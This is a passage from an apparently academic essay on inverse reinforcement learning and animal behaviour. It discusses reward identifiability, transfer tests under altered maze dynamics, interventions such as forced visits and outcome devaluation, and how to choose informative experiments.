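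4. Write the forecasts down before the demonstrator enters the altered environment, then score each one by the log probability it gives to the new choices.

In step 3, the equation to solve is

Q₂(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ · E₂[α ln Σ exp(Q₂(s′,a′)/α)]

where E₂ is an average over next states under P₂. The analyst refits nothing after step 2, so a flexible model cannot adapt to the new choices. If the old record leaves a parameter uncertain, the forecast should be an average over its plausible values.

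Some accounts lack what step 3 needs. A switching-reward model includes a rule for how the mode changes, but the fitted rule describes only the old environment. Nothing in the model implies that the rule will still hold in the new one, so keeping it fixed is an extra assumption. A bare history-dependent policy has no reward from which to derive new behaviour. The analyst can apply the old policy to the new history, but it gives no prediction for kinds of choice it doesn't cover.

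### How a perfect fit can mislead

Reward shaping changes a reward without changing behaviour, but only under the dynamics used to construct it. A shaped reward contains the term Φ(s) − γ · E₁[Φ(s′)]. In the altered environment, the harmless term would be Φ(s) − γ · E₂[Φ(s′)]. An analyst who solves the altered environment with the shaped reward therefore gets the forecast that the true reward would give with an unintended bonus added to each action:

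γ · (E₂[Φ(s′)] − E₁[Φ(s′)])

Suppose a forager earns ln 9 for alternating, and a shaped version of its reward has a potential of 5 when the forager was last at the port. A builder then reroutes the path from the port back to the junction so that it passes through the forager's home. The forager is now always last at home when it chooses, whichever arm it took before, so only the immediate rewards matter. The original reward gives ln 9 for the port and zero for home, which predicts that the forager will take the port arm on 90% of trips. The shaped reward gives −2.30 for the port and zero for home, which predicts 9%.

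Changing the discount factor can make forecasts from the shaped reward similarly inaccurate. With the original reward, a forager that discounts at 0.5 still alternates on 90% of trips. With the shaped reward, which the analyst built for a discount factor of 0.9, the forecast alternation rate is 68% after a visit home and 97% after a visit to the port.

If the reward may also depend on the next state, the error has no limit. At a port that gives water on half of all visits, rewards of 2 with water and 0 without predict the same behaviour as rewards of −8 with water and 10 without, since both pairs average 1. If the port starts to give water on 90% of visits, the average rises to 1.8 for the first pair and falls to −6.2 for the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value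 in the new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to optimal policies, and proves that shaping alone is enough to prevent any guarantee that a reward will transfer to a new discount factor.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) was an influential attempt to avoid such failures. It considered rewards that depend only on the state. This restriction removes much of the freedom to shape the reward, since most shaping terms differ between actions, but it may also exclude the correct reward. If the forager's reward depended only on the last place it visited, its preference between the arms would be the same after either place, and it could not alternate on more than half of its trips. To represent a taste for variety, the analyst would have to enlarge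 the state, for instance to record whether the last trip was an alternation.

### What a second environment adds

Observing the same reward at work under two sets of dynamics can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* had given a condition for this, but one that was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a calculation. At temperature 1, the reward has to satisfy the following equation in each environment i:

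r(s,a) = ln π_i(a|s) + V_i(s) − γ_i · E_i[V_i(s′)]

Setting the right-hand sides for the two environments equal eliminates the reward. This leaves one linear equation for each state and action, with the 2|S| soft values as the unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to an added constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

The rerouted exit passes this test because its four equations have rank three. In the old environment, the forager's log odds of choosing the port after a visit home combine the difference in immediate reward with 0.9 times the difference in value between the two states it could reach. In the rerouted environment, both arms lead to the same state, so the log odds include only the difference in reward. Subtracting the new log odds from the old gives the difference in value, which determines the potential.

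Rolland and colleagues use these equations to recover a reward, but the equations can also test whether any single reward explains behaviour in both environments. Their 100-cell gridworld with four actions gives 400 equations, of which only 199 are independent. If one reward over those cells explains the behaviour, the behaviour must also satisfy 201 further constraints. A clear violation would mean that no fixed Markovian reward over the recorded cells can explain it, provided the demonstrator is soft-optimal and knows the dynamics. The analyst would need accurate estimates, because Rolland and colleagues assume exact policies and warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank.

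Some features of a reward cannot be identified however many environments the analyst uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state that includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves without any influence from the agent or the rest of the state. For the forager, the weather is such a variable. If the forager enjoyed every moment of warm weather, its choices would be the same, because neither arm makes the weather warmer. This ambiguity doesn't affect a forecast as long as the weather remains outside the forager's control, but it would matter if the experimenter added a heated shelter.

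Predicting behaviour therefore doesn't require fully identifying the reward. Behaviour in the old environments is enough to predict the policy in a new one if every reward that fits that behaviour implies the same policy in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this condition too. In a gridworld where wind pushed the agent, the reward was never identifiable, but the reward recovered from four experts acting under different wind distributions gave the correct policy under a new distribution.

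*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a looser standard, under which a reward is transferable if the behaviour it implies stays close to optimal for the true reward across a set of environments. This standard suits an engineer training a robot, but it is too lenient for choosing among explanations, because a policy can take the wrong route every time and still be close to optimal if the two routes are worth almost the same.

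Collecting demonstrations also takes time and effort. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first cycle through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then choose further dynamics to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, this substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Their method assumes that the expert has a reward and tries to infer it. To choose between accounts of the behaviour, the experimenter should instead look for the alteration on which the accounts' predictions differ most.

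### Three alterations of the forager's world

**Both places refill immediately.** In this test, the port and the home store refill as soon as the forager leaves, and the forager knows it. The richer-state forager alternated because visited places stayed empty, so it should now alternate on only half of its trips. The switching, non-Markovian and habit accounts don't depend on the stock, so they still predict an alternation rate of 0.9. If the true rate is 0.9, each choice adds an average of 0.37 nats to the log Bayes factor, and the Bayes factor reaches 100 to one after about 13 choices. If the true rate is 0.5, this takes about nine choices.

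An alternation rate of 0.5 would support the empty-places account. A rate of 0.9 would count against it, but not against every account with a richer state. For example, instant refilling makes no difference if drinking removes the forager's thirst and a stay at home restores it. The true rate could also fall between the forecasts. If it were 0.7, the Bayes factor would reach 100 to one for the empty-places account after about 65 choices, even though both forecasts would be wrong. The analyst should therefore compare each forecast with the observed rate as well as with the other forecast.

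In the original environment, the left door always led to the port and the right door led home, so alternating between places meant alternating between doors. In the altered environment, the experimenter randomly chooses which door leads where before each trip, and a light shows the forager the arrangement. A forager with a habit of alternating doors will keep doing that, so it will alternate between places on only half of its trips. A forager with a reward for alternating between places will use the light to choose a door and will alternate between places on 90% of its trips.

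If the analyst scores each trip together with its arrangement, the evidence reaches 100 to one after five or six trips on average, whereas the overall rate of alternating places would need nine to 13. Both foragers behave alike when the arrangement is the same as on the last trip, but when it has swapped, the forager with the door habit changes place with probability 0.1 and the one with the reward does so with probability 0.9.

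This alteration rules out only habits tied to doors, because a habit of going to the place not visited last would also transfer. A recurrent network could predict either result, since doors and places always matched in its training data and it could have learned to rely on either.

**Two ports at different distances from home.** The remaining alteration tests whether the demonstrator plans ahead. Two identical water ports each lie three steps from the junction, but one is a single step from home and the other is five. The forager in this example is less noisy than before, with a choice sensitivity 1/α of 10. It gets a reward of 1 for water and 1 for reaching home afterwards. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a reward reached after k steps counts for 0.9ᵏ. The calculation ignores everything after it gets home.

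The water is worth the same at both ports. By way of the near port, the forager gets home after four steps, and by way of the far one after eight. The difference in value is

0.9⁴ − 0.9⁸ = 0.656 − 0.430 ≈ 0.226

Multiplying by the sensitivity gives log odds of 2.26, so a forager that plans for water and then home picks the near port with probability about 0.90. A forager that plans only for its current mode still picks each port with probability 0.5. A switching forager that foresees its switch to home mode behaves like the first. If it expects the switch with probability 0.9 and doesn't plan for the alternative, its predicted probability of picking the near port falls only to 0.88. The test therefore shows whether a forager plans beyond its current goal, but not whether its goals switch.

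A clear preference for the near port counts against planning for the current mode alone, whatever the discount factor. The lack of a clear preference is harder to interpret, because it may reflect the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay reduces the value of a reward so little that the planner picks the near port with probability only 0.59. With a factor of 0.5, it discounts home so heavily that the probability is 0.64. The discount factor had no effect on choices in the original two-place record, so the analyst has to estimate it from other choices before making the forecast.

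The forager could also prefer the near port for other reasons, such as familiar smells. The experimenter could check this by carrying the forager home from both ports in the same amount of time. If the preference comes from planning, it should then disappear.

| Account | Alternates places, instant refill | Alternates places, shuffled doors | Picks the near port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer state, places stay empty after a visit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
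| Non-Markovian reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Switching, plans for the current mode | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Switching, foresees its switches | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.90 |
| Habit of alternating places | 0.9 | 0.9 | No forecast |
| Habit of alternating doors | 0.9 | 0.5 | No forecast |

None of the alterations in the table distinguishes a non-Markovian reward from switching with foresight. Where the habit of alternating places yields a prediction, the prediction is the same as for the other two.

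### Models that fit well and travel badly

Economists have compared how well models fit with how well they transfer on a larger scale than researchers who study animal behaviour have. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) used data from 44 groups of people who had stated the sure payment they considered equal in value to various lotteries. It compared expected utility, cumulative prospect theory and two machine-learning methods, a random forest and a kernel regression.

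When training and test data came from the same group, both machine-learning methods predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error 1.06 times that of the random forest on average. When the models were trained on one group and tested on another, the machine-learning methods' errors in the worst cases, at the 95th percentile, were roughly twice those of the economic models.

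The exception was a set of thirty groups from a single study that used almost the same 27 lotteries in every country. Among these groups, the four methods' transfer errors were indistinguishable. So new people alone do not explain the machine-learning methods' poor results, which occurred when the lotteries were new too.

For example, someone values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. An expected-utility curve can fit this answer exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts 3 for every lottery. The next lottery pays 20 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, and the person values it at 11. The expected-utility curve predicts 10.8, while the tree still predicts 3.

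For the labyrinth mice, testing a model on new animals in the same maze is like asking new people about the same lotteries. Rebuilding the maze is like changing the lotteries, and a model with the right structure should gain an advantage after such a change. The comparison is limited because the lottery data involve single choices with no planning. Better transfer also shows only that prospect theory's structure carries over better than the tree's, not that people follow the theory.

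Structural econometrics estimates preferences largely to make such forecasts. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a model without preferences can predict the effect of a policy when past policies varied enough, but not when the proposed policy has no close precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation in the rate. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of lower rates. This prediction does not test the model until someone compares it with the results of a real reform.

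Todd and Wolpin made that kind of comparison in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). They estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and fertility without data from after the subsidy began. Their forecasts of its effects broadly matched the results of a randomised experiment. Such experiments are rare, so Keane and Wolpin suggested a substitute in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation* (2007). They held out people whose welfare regime was very different from that of the people used for estimation. An animal researcher with records from several mazes could do the same by holding out the most unusual layout instead of a random fifth of the trajectories.

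Success in tests like these supports the model as a whole, including its assumptions about beliefs and planning. It is weaker evidence for any one part, such as a fixed reward, unless a rival model without that part predicts behaviour less accurately.

### Rats and people among moving barriers

In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) changed a maze 25 times while keeping the goal in the same place. Nine rats explored a real maze made of a 10 by 10 grid of removable sections, and 18 people explored a virtual copy. Both groups first learned to find the hidden goal with every section in place. The team then removed sections to block the direct route, and gave each participant ten trials of up to 45 seconds on each layout.

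The team compared three simulated agents that pursued the same reward in different ways. A model-free agent stores the value of each action and has no map. A model-based agent learns a map and searches it for a route. An agent with a successor representation stores which places it tends to visit from each starting point, and combines these predictions with the reward. After the environment changed, the model-free agent tended to stay near the blocked route. The model-based agent explored until its map was accurate again. The successor agent at first made errors because its predictions were outdated, but it corrected them within a few trials.

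The successor agent fit the choices best, ahead of the model-based agent by 538 nats for the people and 225 for the rats. This is only about 0.1 nats per trial, but the advantage was consistent across individuals. The successor agent was the most likely model on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. People's routes were closer to the model-based agent's in the first five trials on a layout and closer to the successor agent's in the last five.

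De Cothi and colleagues estimated each participant's learning rate and discount factor from choices in the altered mazes, so these results are not pure forecasts. The results also compare ways of planning rather than rewards, but they show a weakness in the four-step test. Solving the soft update again for P₂ amounts to assuming that the demonstrator plans perfectly with an up-to-date map. If a rat relies on old predictions for a few trials, its choices will differ from the forecast even when the analyst has identified its reward correctly.

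### When the demonstrator has not learned the change

A failed forecast may therefore mean only that the demonstrator doesn't know about the new dynamics. This is the main objection to transfer tests, and it applies fully to the refill test. Suppose the forager alternates because places used to stay empty, and let b be the probability it assigns to a place it has just visited being full again. The difference in value between the arms is then (1 − b) · ln 9. The forager still alternates on 90% of trips if b = 0, and on 75% if b = 0.5. The rate falls to the forecast of 50% only when b reaches 1.

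The forager may also learn slowly, because it finds out about the refilling only when it repeats a visit. If it repeats a visit on one trip in ten, there is about a 25% chance that it will make no repeat visits in the first 13 trips. By then the Bayes factor would typically have reached 100 to one in favour of the wrong account.

The experimenter needs evidence about beliefs that doesn't come from the new choices. Estimating b from those choices, the general approach of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, would defeat the purpose of the refill test, because some value of b fits any alternation rate between 0.5 and 0.9.

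The most direct control is to train the demonstrator on the change first. The experimenter could close one arm for several trips, so that the forager keeps finding the other place full, and score only the free choices that follow. But a habit can also adapt if the forager has enough trials to relearn it. The most useful choices therefore come after the forager has learned the new dynamics but before it has practised the choice itself. In the two-port test, for example, the experimenter could let the forager explore the new corridors while both ports are dry, then score its first few trips for water.

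The experimenter could also measure beliefs separately. People can say how likely they think the port is to be full. For an animal, the experimenter could record whether it starts licking before water arrives at a port it has just emptied. If such a measure put b near 0.5, the empty-places account would predict a rate of 0.75, and the analyst could no longer adjust b to fit the result.

To check that the forager understands the arrangement, the experimenter can include a choice for which all the relevant accounts predict the same behaviour. In the door test, the experimenter could sometimes put a favourite food in one of the two places and show the forager where it is. If the forager reliably takes the correct door, it can read the light, so a failure to alternate places on ordinary trips is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the arrangement.

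The time course of errors also helps to distinguish ignorance from a wrong reward, because only errors that come from ignorance should shrink as the demonstrator gains experience. In de Cothi and colleagues' study, both species reached the goal more often in the last five trials on a layout than in the first five. The starting points became harder over the ten trials, so the improvement understates how much they learned. An experimenter who wants to read a learning curve directly should keep the difficulty constant or vary it at random.

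Finally, the alteration may change the reward itself, since a port that refills faster can leave an animal less thirsty. In the refill test this effect should be small, because a forager that alternated because of empty places gets 0.5 drinks per trip after the change, up from 0.45. In other designs, the experimenter can adjust the size of each drink to keep total intake the same. The experimenter can also restore the original dynamics afterwards as a further check. If the forager knows that the old rule is back and still doesn't return to alternating on 90% of trips, something treated as fixed in the forecasts must have changed during the test.

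## Interventions on the agent's past and internal state

A transfer test changes the environment and leaves the demonstrator to discover the change. An experimenter can also keep the environment fixed and intervene on the demonstrator, by choosing where it goes on one trip, making it thirsty, or making something it used to want unappealing to it.

An experimenter who sets a variable from outside can separate explanations that passive observation cannot, because the forager's visits are normally correlated with its hidden state. A forager in water mode goes to the port, so a visit is also evidence that it was in water mode. If the experimenter sends the forager to the port, the visit happens whatever the mode was. Any effect of this forced visit on the next choice must then come from the visit itself or from how the experimenter brought it about.

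### A forced visit to the port

Suppose the forager has just chosen to go to the port. On the next trip, the experimenter closes the way home, leaving only the port open. On the trip after that, both arms are open again.

The open-loop forager that always obeys its mode was in water mode on the first trip. Its mode flips with probability 0.9 before each of the next two trips, and it is back in water mode if the mode flips both times or neither time:

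0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

It therefore chooses the port with probability 0.82. If the choice depends on the last place visited, the forager chooses the port with probability 0.10, because it has just been there.

Without intervention, these two foragers both go to the port with probability 0.10 after two port visits in a row. For the open-loop forager, the probability is this low because choosing the port a second time shows that its mode failed to flip. A forced second visit gives no evidence about the mode, so the probability of a third visit is different. In the notation of causal inference, where do(·) marks something set from outside, the open-loop forager has P(port | port, port) = 0.10 but P(port | port, do(port)) = 0.82.

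If the forager chooses the port after the forced visit, the odds in favour of open-loop switching rise by a factor of 0.82/0.10 = 8.2. If it goes home, they fall by a factor of 0.90/0.18 = 5. Each forced trial gives an average of 1.4 nats of evidence if the forager is open-loop and 1.2 nats if the last place matters, so about four forced trials bring the Bayes factor to 100. With free choices alone, the test needed about 18 million choices to reach similar odds for an open-loop forager that lapsed once in 10,000 trips.

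The closed-loop forager also has a probability of 0.10, because a visit to the port usually puts it in home mode whether or not it chose to go. The emptied port, the taste for variety and the habit all give 0.10 too. The forced visit therefore shows whether the hidden variable changes by itself or in response to what happens to the forager, but not whether that variable is a motive.

The figure of 0.82 also depends on an assumption about the clock. If the open-loop mode flips only before trips on which the forager has a choice, the forced trip doesn't count. The mode then flips once between the two free choices, and the probability of choosing the port is 0.10, the same as for a forager that remembers its last visit. The experimenter can deal with this by sometimes forcing a visit home instead:

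| After a free visit to the port | Chooses port after forced port visit | Chooses port after forced home visit |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, mode flips on every trip | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Open-loop, mode flips only at free choices | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Last place visited matters | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Under open-loop switching, the place the forager is forced to visit doesn't affect its next choice, however the clock runs. The difference between the two columns is therefore a safer test than either alone. A difference of zero doesn't rule out every kind of memory, because a memory that records only the forager's own decisions would produce the same numbers as the middle row.

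*Comprehensive behavioral analysis of voltage-gated calcium channel beta-anchoring and -regulatory protein knockout* describes trials of this kind. Mice had to enter one arm of a T-maze, waited three seconds and then chose freely. The forced arm varied pseudo-randomly, with equal numbers of left and right, and choosing the other arm counted as correct. An open-loop forager would be correct on 50% of such trials, however regularly it alternated when left alone. A score reliably above or below 50% means the forced visit influenced the choice.

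*PDZD8-deficient mice manifest behavioral abnormalities related to emotion, cognition, and adaptation* used a similar task and varied the delay before the free choice from 3 to 60 seconds. Varying the delay helps to distinguish the effect of memory from that of a reward that depends on past visits, because a memory may fade within a minute, whereas an emptied port that refills only after the animal goes elsewhere stays empty however long it waits.

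### Drinks, hunger and thirst

An experimenter can change the forager's thirst without changing the last place it visited. Suppose the forager has just come from home, and the experimenter gives it as much water at the junction as it would have drunk at the port. If thirst is the missing variable, and a forager that isn't thirsty values home ln 9 more than the port, the probability of choosing the port falls from 0.90 to 0.10. If the missing variable is the last place visited, the probability stays at 0.90.

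A drop to 0.10 would show that drinking, not visiting, affects the forager's behaviour. It would still be consistent with two descriptions of the forager, one in which thirst is part of the state under a single fixed reward and one in which drinking switches a closed-loop mode.

Real experiments on hunger and thirst have usually changed something else at the same time. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) kept nematode worms at 20°C with or without food, then tracked them for an hour on a temperature gradient. They fitted a value function to each group, using the temperature and its rate of change as the state. The fed worms' value function peaked at 20°C, with higher values for warming when the worm was colder than that and for cooling when it was warmer. The starved worms' value function was lower at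 20°C than at the surrounding temperatures and showed no preference for warming or cooling. Both groups also tended to move along lines of constant temperature.

The starved worms were hungry, but they had also experienced 20°C without food. Hunger may have changed what they valued, or they may have wanted food all along and remembered where it was missing. To distinguish these explanations, one could keep worms at 20°C with food and then starve them at a different temperature. They should still head for 20°C if memory drives the behaviour, but avoid it if hunger alone reverses the preference. Yamaguchi and colleagues hypothesise that the fed worms' directed movement comes from learning to associate temperature with food.

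The worm experiments also show that a fitted value function can change without any change of motive. In worms that lacked the AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature, the fitted value no longer depended on how fast the temperature changed. These worms had lost a sense, but an analyst who did not know about the missing neurons might have thought that the worms wanted something different.

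Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, recorded the ten thirsty mice that Ke and colleagues later modelled and a second group of ten mice that had free food and water in their cage. The second group got nothing from the port in the maze, and the team excluded one of its mice because it barely entered the maze. The thirsty mice spent 47% of the night in the maze, and the mice with free water spent 44%. Exploration, defined as everything except direct runs to the port or the exit, took up 84% of the thirsty mice's time in the maze and 95% of the other group's.

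The thirsty mice explored in nearly the same way as the others. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the efficiency of exploration by dividing 32 by the number of end-node visits a mouse needed to see 32 of the 64 end nodes. A perfect explorer scores 1 and a random walker 0.23. The thirsty mice averaged 0.385 and the others 0.384. The two groups also had nearly the same turning biases at junctions, such as a preference for going forward over turning back.

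The switching account predicts this if thirst leaves the exploring mode unchanged and adds a goal that the mouse pursues some of the time. If thirst pulled every decision slightly towards the port, exploration should have changed as well. However, the matching numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the definition of exploring excludes direct runs to water and a measure that covers the whole maze could miss a pull near the port. Only the thirsty mice stopped often at the end node next to the port, perhaps because they wanted to be there or because they missed the last turn.

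Only the thirsty mice had a working port, so the comparison cannot show whether thirst or the port mattered. Separating the two would require testing thirsty mice with a dry port and non-thirsty mice with a working one. Without new animals, an analyst could still fit a switching-reward model to the thirsty mice, remove the water mode and predict the paths of the other nine. If the exploring and home modes are real parts of the mouse's motivation, they should predict these paths without being refitted.

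Rosenberg and colleagues also tested whether the mice had stored the route to water in the maze itself, for example as a scent trail. After four mice had learned the route, the team rotated the maze 180 degrees, so that any marks now led to the opposite end node. Three of the mice went to the real port before visiting the opposite node, and the fourth visited the opposite node once before going to the port. For an hour or more afterwards, the mice visited the opposite node 1.8 times as often as before the rotation, but they still went to the port about five times as often as to that node. The mice had noticed the change, but they navigated mainly by their own memory or by cues outside the maze. If a richer state explains these runs, the extra variable is therefore unlikely to be a mark that the mouse left behind.

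### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on what its outcome is worth. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then made one group averse to the lever's food and a control group averse to the second food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the aversion came from pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats were tested with a lever that gave no food, those averse to the lever's food pressed less than the controls.

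Later tests confirmed that both groups had acquired about equally strong aversions, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. Withholding the food during the test was equally important, because otherwise the rats could have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant, which would weaken even a habit. Without the food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad.

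A habit does not depend on the value of the food, so a rat that presses with probability 0.9 out of habit should press just as often at the start of the test, even if the food has lost its value. If the rat presses because the food is worth ln 9 more than doing something else, the probability should fall to 0.5 when that advantage disappears, and further if the food becomes unpleasant.

Suppose the experimenter makes the port's water worthless to the forager, away from the maze, and then records the forager's first choice after a visit home. A switching forager is in water mode with probability 0.9. Neither arm is now worth anything in that mode, so it picks one at random, and its overall probability of going to the port is 0.45.

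The forager whose places stay empty still benefits from visiting the port, because going there restocks its home. With a discount factor of 0.9, solving the soft update again gives a probability of 0.74 that it chooses the port. The forager that prefers variety never valued the water, so it still chooses the port with probability 0.90, as would a forager acting from habit.

The table gives the probability of choosing the port after each intervention. The drink and the devaluation both come after a visit home. In the closed-loop row, the last place visited sets the mode.

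| Account | Free, then forced, port visit | Drink at the junction | Port water worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, open-loop | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Switching, closed-loop | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Richer state, places stay empty | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Richer state, thirst | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Non-Markovian reward for alternating | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Habit of alternating | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

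The thirsty forager's 0.50 is based on the assumption that it wouldn't drink the worthless water, so a trip to the port would change nothing for it. None of the three interventions distinguishes between the last two rows. If behaviour persists after an outcome is devalued, it doesn't depend on that outcome's value. This is evidence for a habit only if the outcome was the only plausible source of reward.

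Devaluation can also miss a reward that drives behaviour. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, with the order reversed for half of the rats. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, they injected half the rats with lithium chloride immediately and the others six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often.

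In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection at once, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. It seems the rats had to discover that they now disliked the sugar water before the dislike affected the first action. The same laboratory had found a similar pattern after feeding rats until they were full, so a change in hunger may also not affect an early action at first.

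A model that changes the reward and solves the soft update again would immediately make both actions less likely. An analyst who tested only the first action, in rats that had not tasted the sugar water again, would wrongly call it a habit. The same mistake is possible in a maze, where the first turn of a run comes long before the water.

### Choosing the next experiment

With several possible interventions, the experimenter can calculate how much each is likely to reveal. Let w_i be the current probability of model M_i. The uncertainty about which model is right is the entropy

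H(w) = −Σ w_i ln w_i, summed over the models

The expected information gain of an experiment x is the average reduction in this uncertainty:

EIG(x) = H(w) − Σ P(o|x) · H(w|o,x), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here P(o|x) is the probability of the outcome averaged over the models, and H(w|o,x) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it.

Suppose open-loop switching, with a flip on every trip, and a memory of the last place are equally probable. The initial uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After a free port visit and a forced one, the average probability of choosing the port is (0.82 + 0.10)/2 = 0.46. Choosing the port would raise the probability of open-loop switching to 0.89 and leave an uncertainty of 0.34 nats. Going home would lower it to 0.17 and leave 0.45 nats. The expected gain is

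0.69 − (0.46 × 0.34 + 0.54 × 0.45) ≈ 0.29 nats

Forcing a visit home instead gains only 0.007 nats, because the two models then give the port probabilities of 0.82 and 0.90. A free choice would gain nothing, because the two models make the same prediction for it.

The ranking depends on which models are compared. If we add the clock that advances only at free choices as a third model, and all three are equally probable, forcing a visit home becomes slightly better than forcing a visit to the port (0.30 nats against 0.27). An experiment that looks useless for comparing two models can therefore be the best one when a third is added.

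The forced trip itself gives no information, because every model makes the same prediction when only one arm is open. The information comes from the forager's next free choice, so a planner that considers only the next trip would assign no value to forcing a visit.

Murjani and Patel, who proved when the odds between two models never change, found the same difficulty in their simulations. Each experiment was a sequence of actions fixed in advance. In all four of their test environments, every possible first action had an expected gain of exactly zero. A one-step search adds whichever action has the highest immediate gain, so it had to break the tie by the order in which the program listed the actions.

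The one-step search succeeded in two environments and failed in the other two. In a task with several slot machines, the experiment required playing two different machines in the right order, and neither play gave any information by itself. The search failed there regardless of the order in which the actions were listed. In a maze, it found nothing with the original list of actions but found a perfect experiment when Murjani and Patel reversed the list. Comparing all action sequences of the required length worked in all four environments, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

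Planning gave no advantage over random exploration in these small environments, where two to four actions were enough to separate the models. Murjani and Patel then simulated corridors in which the informative action was available only at the far end, which random exploration became less likely to reach as the corridors got longer. At depth eight, with five trajectories, the planned experiments gave an average log₁₀ Bayes factor of 3.01, or about 1,000 to one, while random exploration gave 0.06, or about 1.15 to one. At depth two, planning gave 3.01 and random exploration gave 1.51.

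The exact size of this advantage is uncertain. Each planned trajectory added 0.60 to the log₁₀ Bayes factor, so a single successful trajectory among the 50 random ones would produce the average of 0.06 over ten runs. Random exploration is also a weak baseline. At depth eight, the planned experiment was 256 times as likely as random exploration to produce a record that separates the models, but only about 8 times as likely as a standard heuristic from software for learning automata.

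*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method for choosing experiments specifically for reward machines. The method must also learn which places count as the same event, which the team's earlier method took as given. It starts with all the machines consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour after short histories. It then looks for two longer histories that end in the same place but split the candidates, ideally in half, over whether both lead to the same machine state. Finally, it checks how the demonstrator acts after each history. If the actions differ, every candidate in which both histories lead to the same state is wrong.

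One candidate machine for the forager might store only the last place visited, while another also stores whether the last trip was a repeat. The histories "port, home" and "home, home" lead to the same state in the first machine and to different states in the second. If the probabilities of the forager's next choice differ between the two histories, the first machine is wrong.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method in a 16-cell grid, where a simulated robot carried items from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoided a danger zone. More than 150,000 candidate machines were consistent with histories of up to three steps, and the team kept 10,000 of them. The method used 100 candidates to rank pairs of histories and queried at most 250 pairs at each further length. By length 12, it had found the correct machine in all 15 trials, though the names of states and events could differ. Randomly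 chosen pairs produced no useful constraint even by length 20.

In the four-room patrol task, the method succeeded in 29 of 30 trials by length 13 when it used 200 candidates to rank the pairs. Random queries still left 378 candidates on average, compared with the 36 that differ only in names. The method stored the pairs of histories with different behaviour in 0.15 gigabytes, whereas an exhaustive list needed almost 25 gigabytes at length 9.

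A query halves the candidates only if the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories. If it acts the same, the query gives no information, because different machine states can produce the same behaviour. The action probabilities must also be exact, as in the team's earlier method. With an animal, the experimenter would have to close doors to lead it through each history many times, and would still only get an estimate of those probabilities.

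Shehab and colleagues distinguish between memory that an agent needs because it cannot see everything and memory that its task requires. Their method, like the earlier one, assumes the second kind, so it cannot test whether the demonstrator has a reward machine.

### Side effects and controls

An intervention can change more than the experimenter intended. A closed door may frustrate the forager and make it give up its current goal. Suppose this reverses its next choice on 30% of forced trials. After a free and a forced port visit, the probability of choosing the port then falls from 0.82 to 0.63 for the open-loop forager and rises from 0.10 to 0.34 for the one that remembers its last visit. Each trial gives about 0.17 nats of evidence, so a Bayes factor of 100 takes about 27 trials, even if the analyst knows how often frustration reverses the choice. If it reversed half of the choices, both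 probabilities would be 0.5 and the choice after a forced visit could not distinguish the two foragers.

To check for this, the experimenter can close a door on some free trips and reopen it before the forager chooses. If the moving door disturbs the forager, it should alternate on fewer than 90% of these trips. The forager might still react differently to a door that stays shut. As a second check, the experimenter can force a visit home after a visit to the port, because the forager would usually have gone home anyway. If it remembers its last visit, it should then choose the port on 90% of trips. A lower rate would suggest that the forcing itself had an effect.

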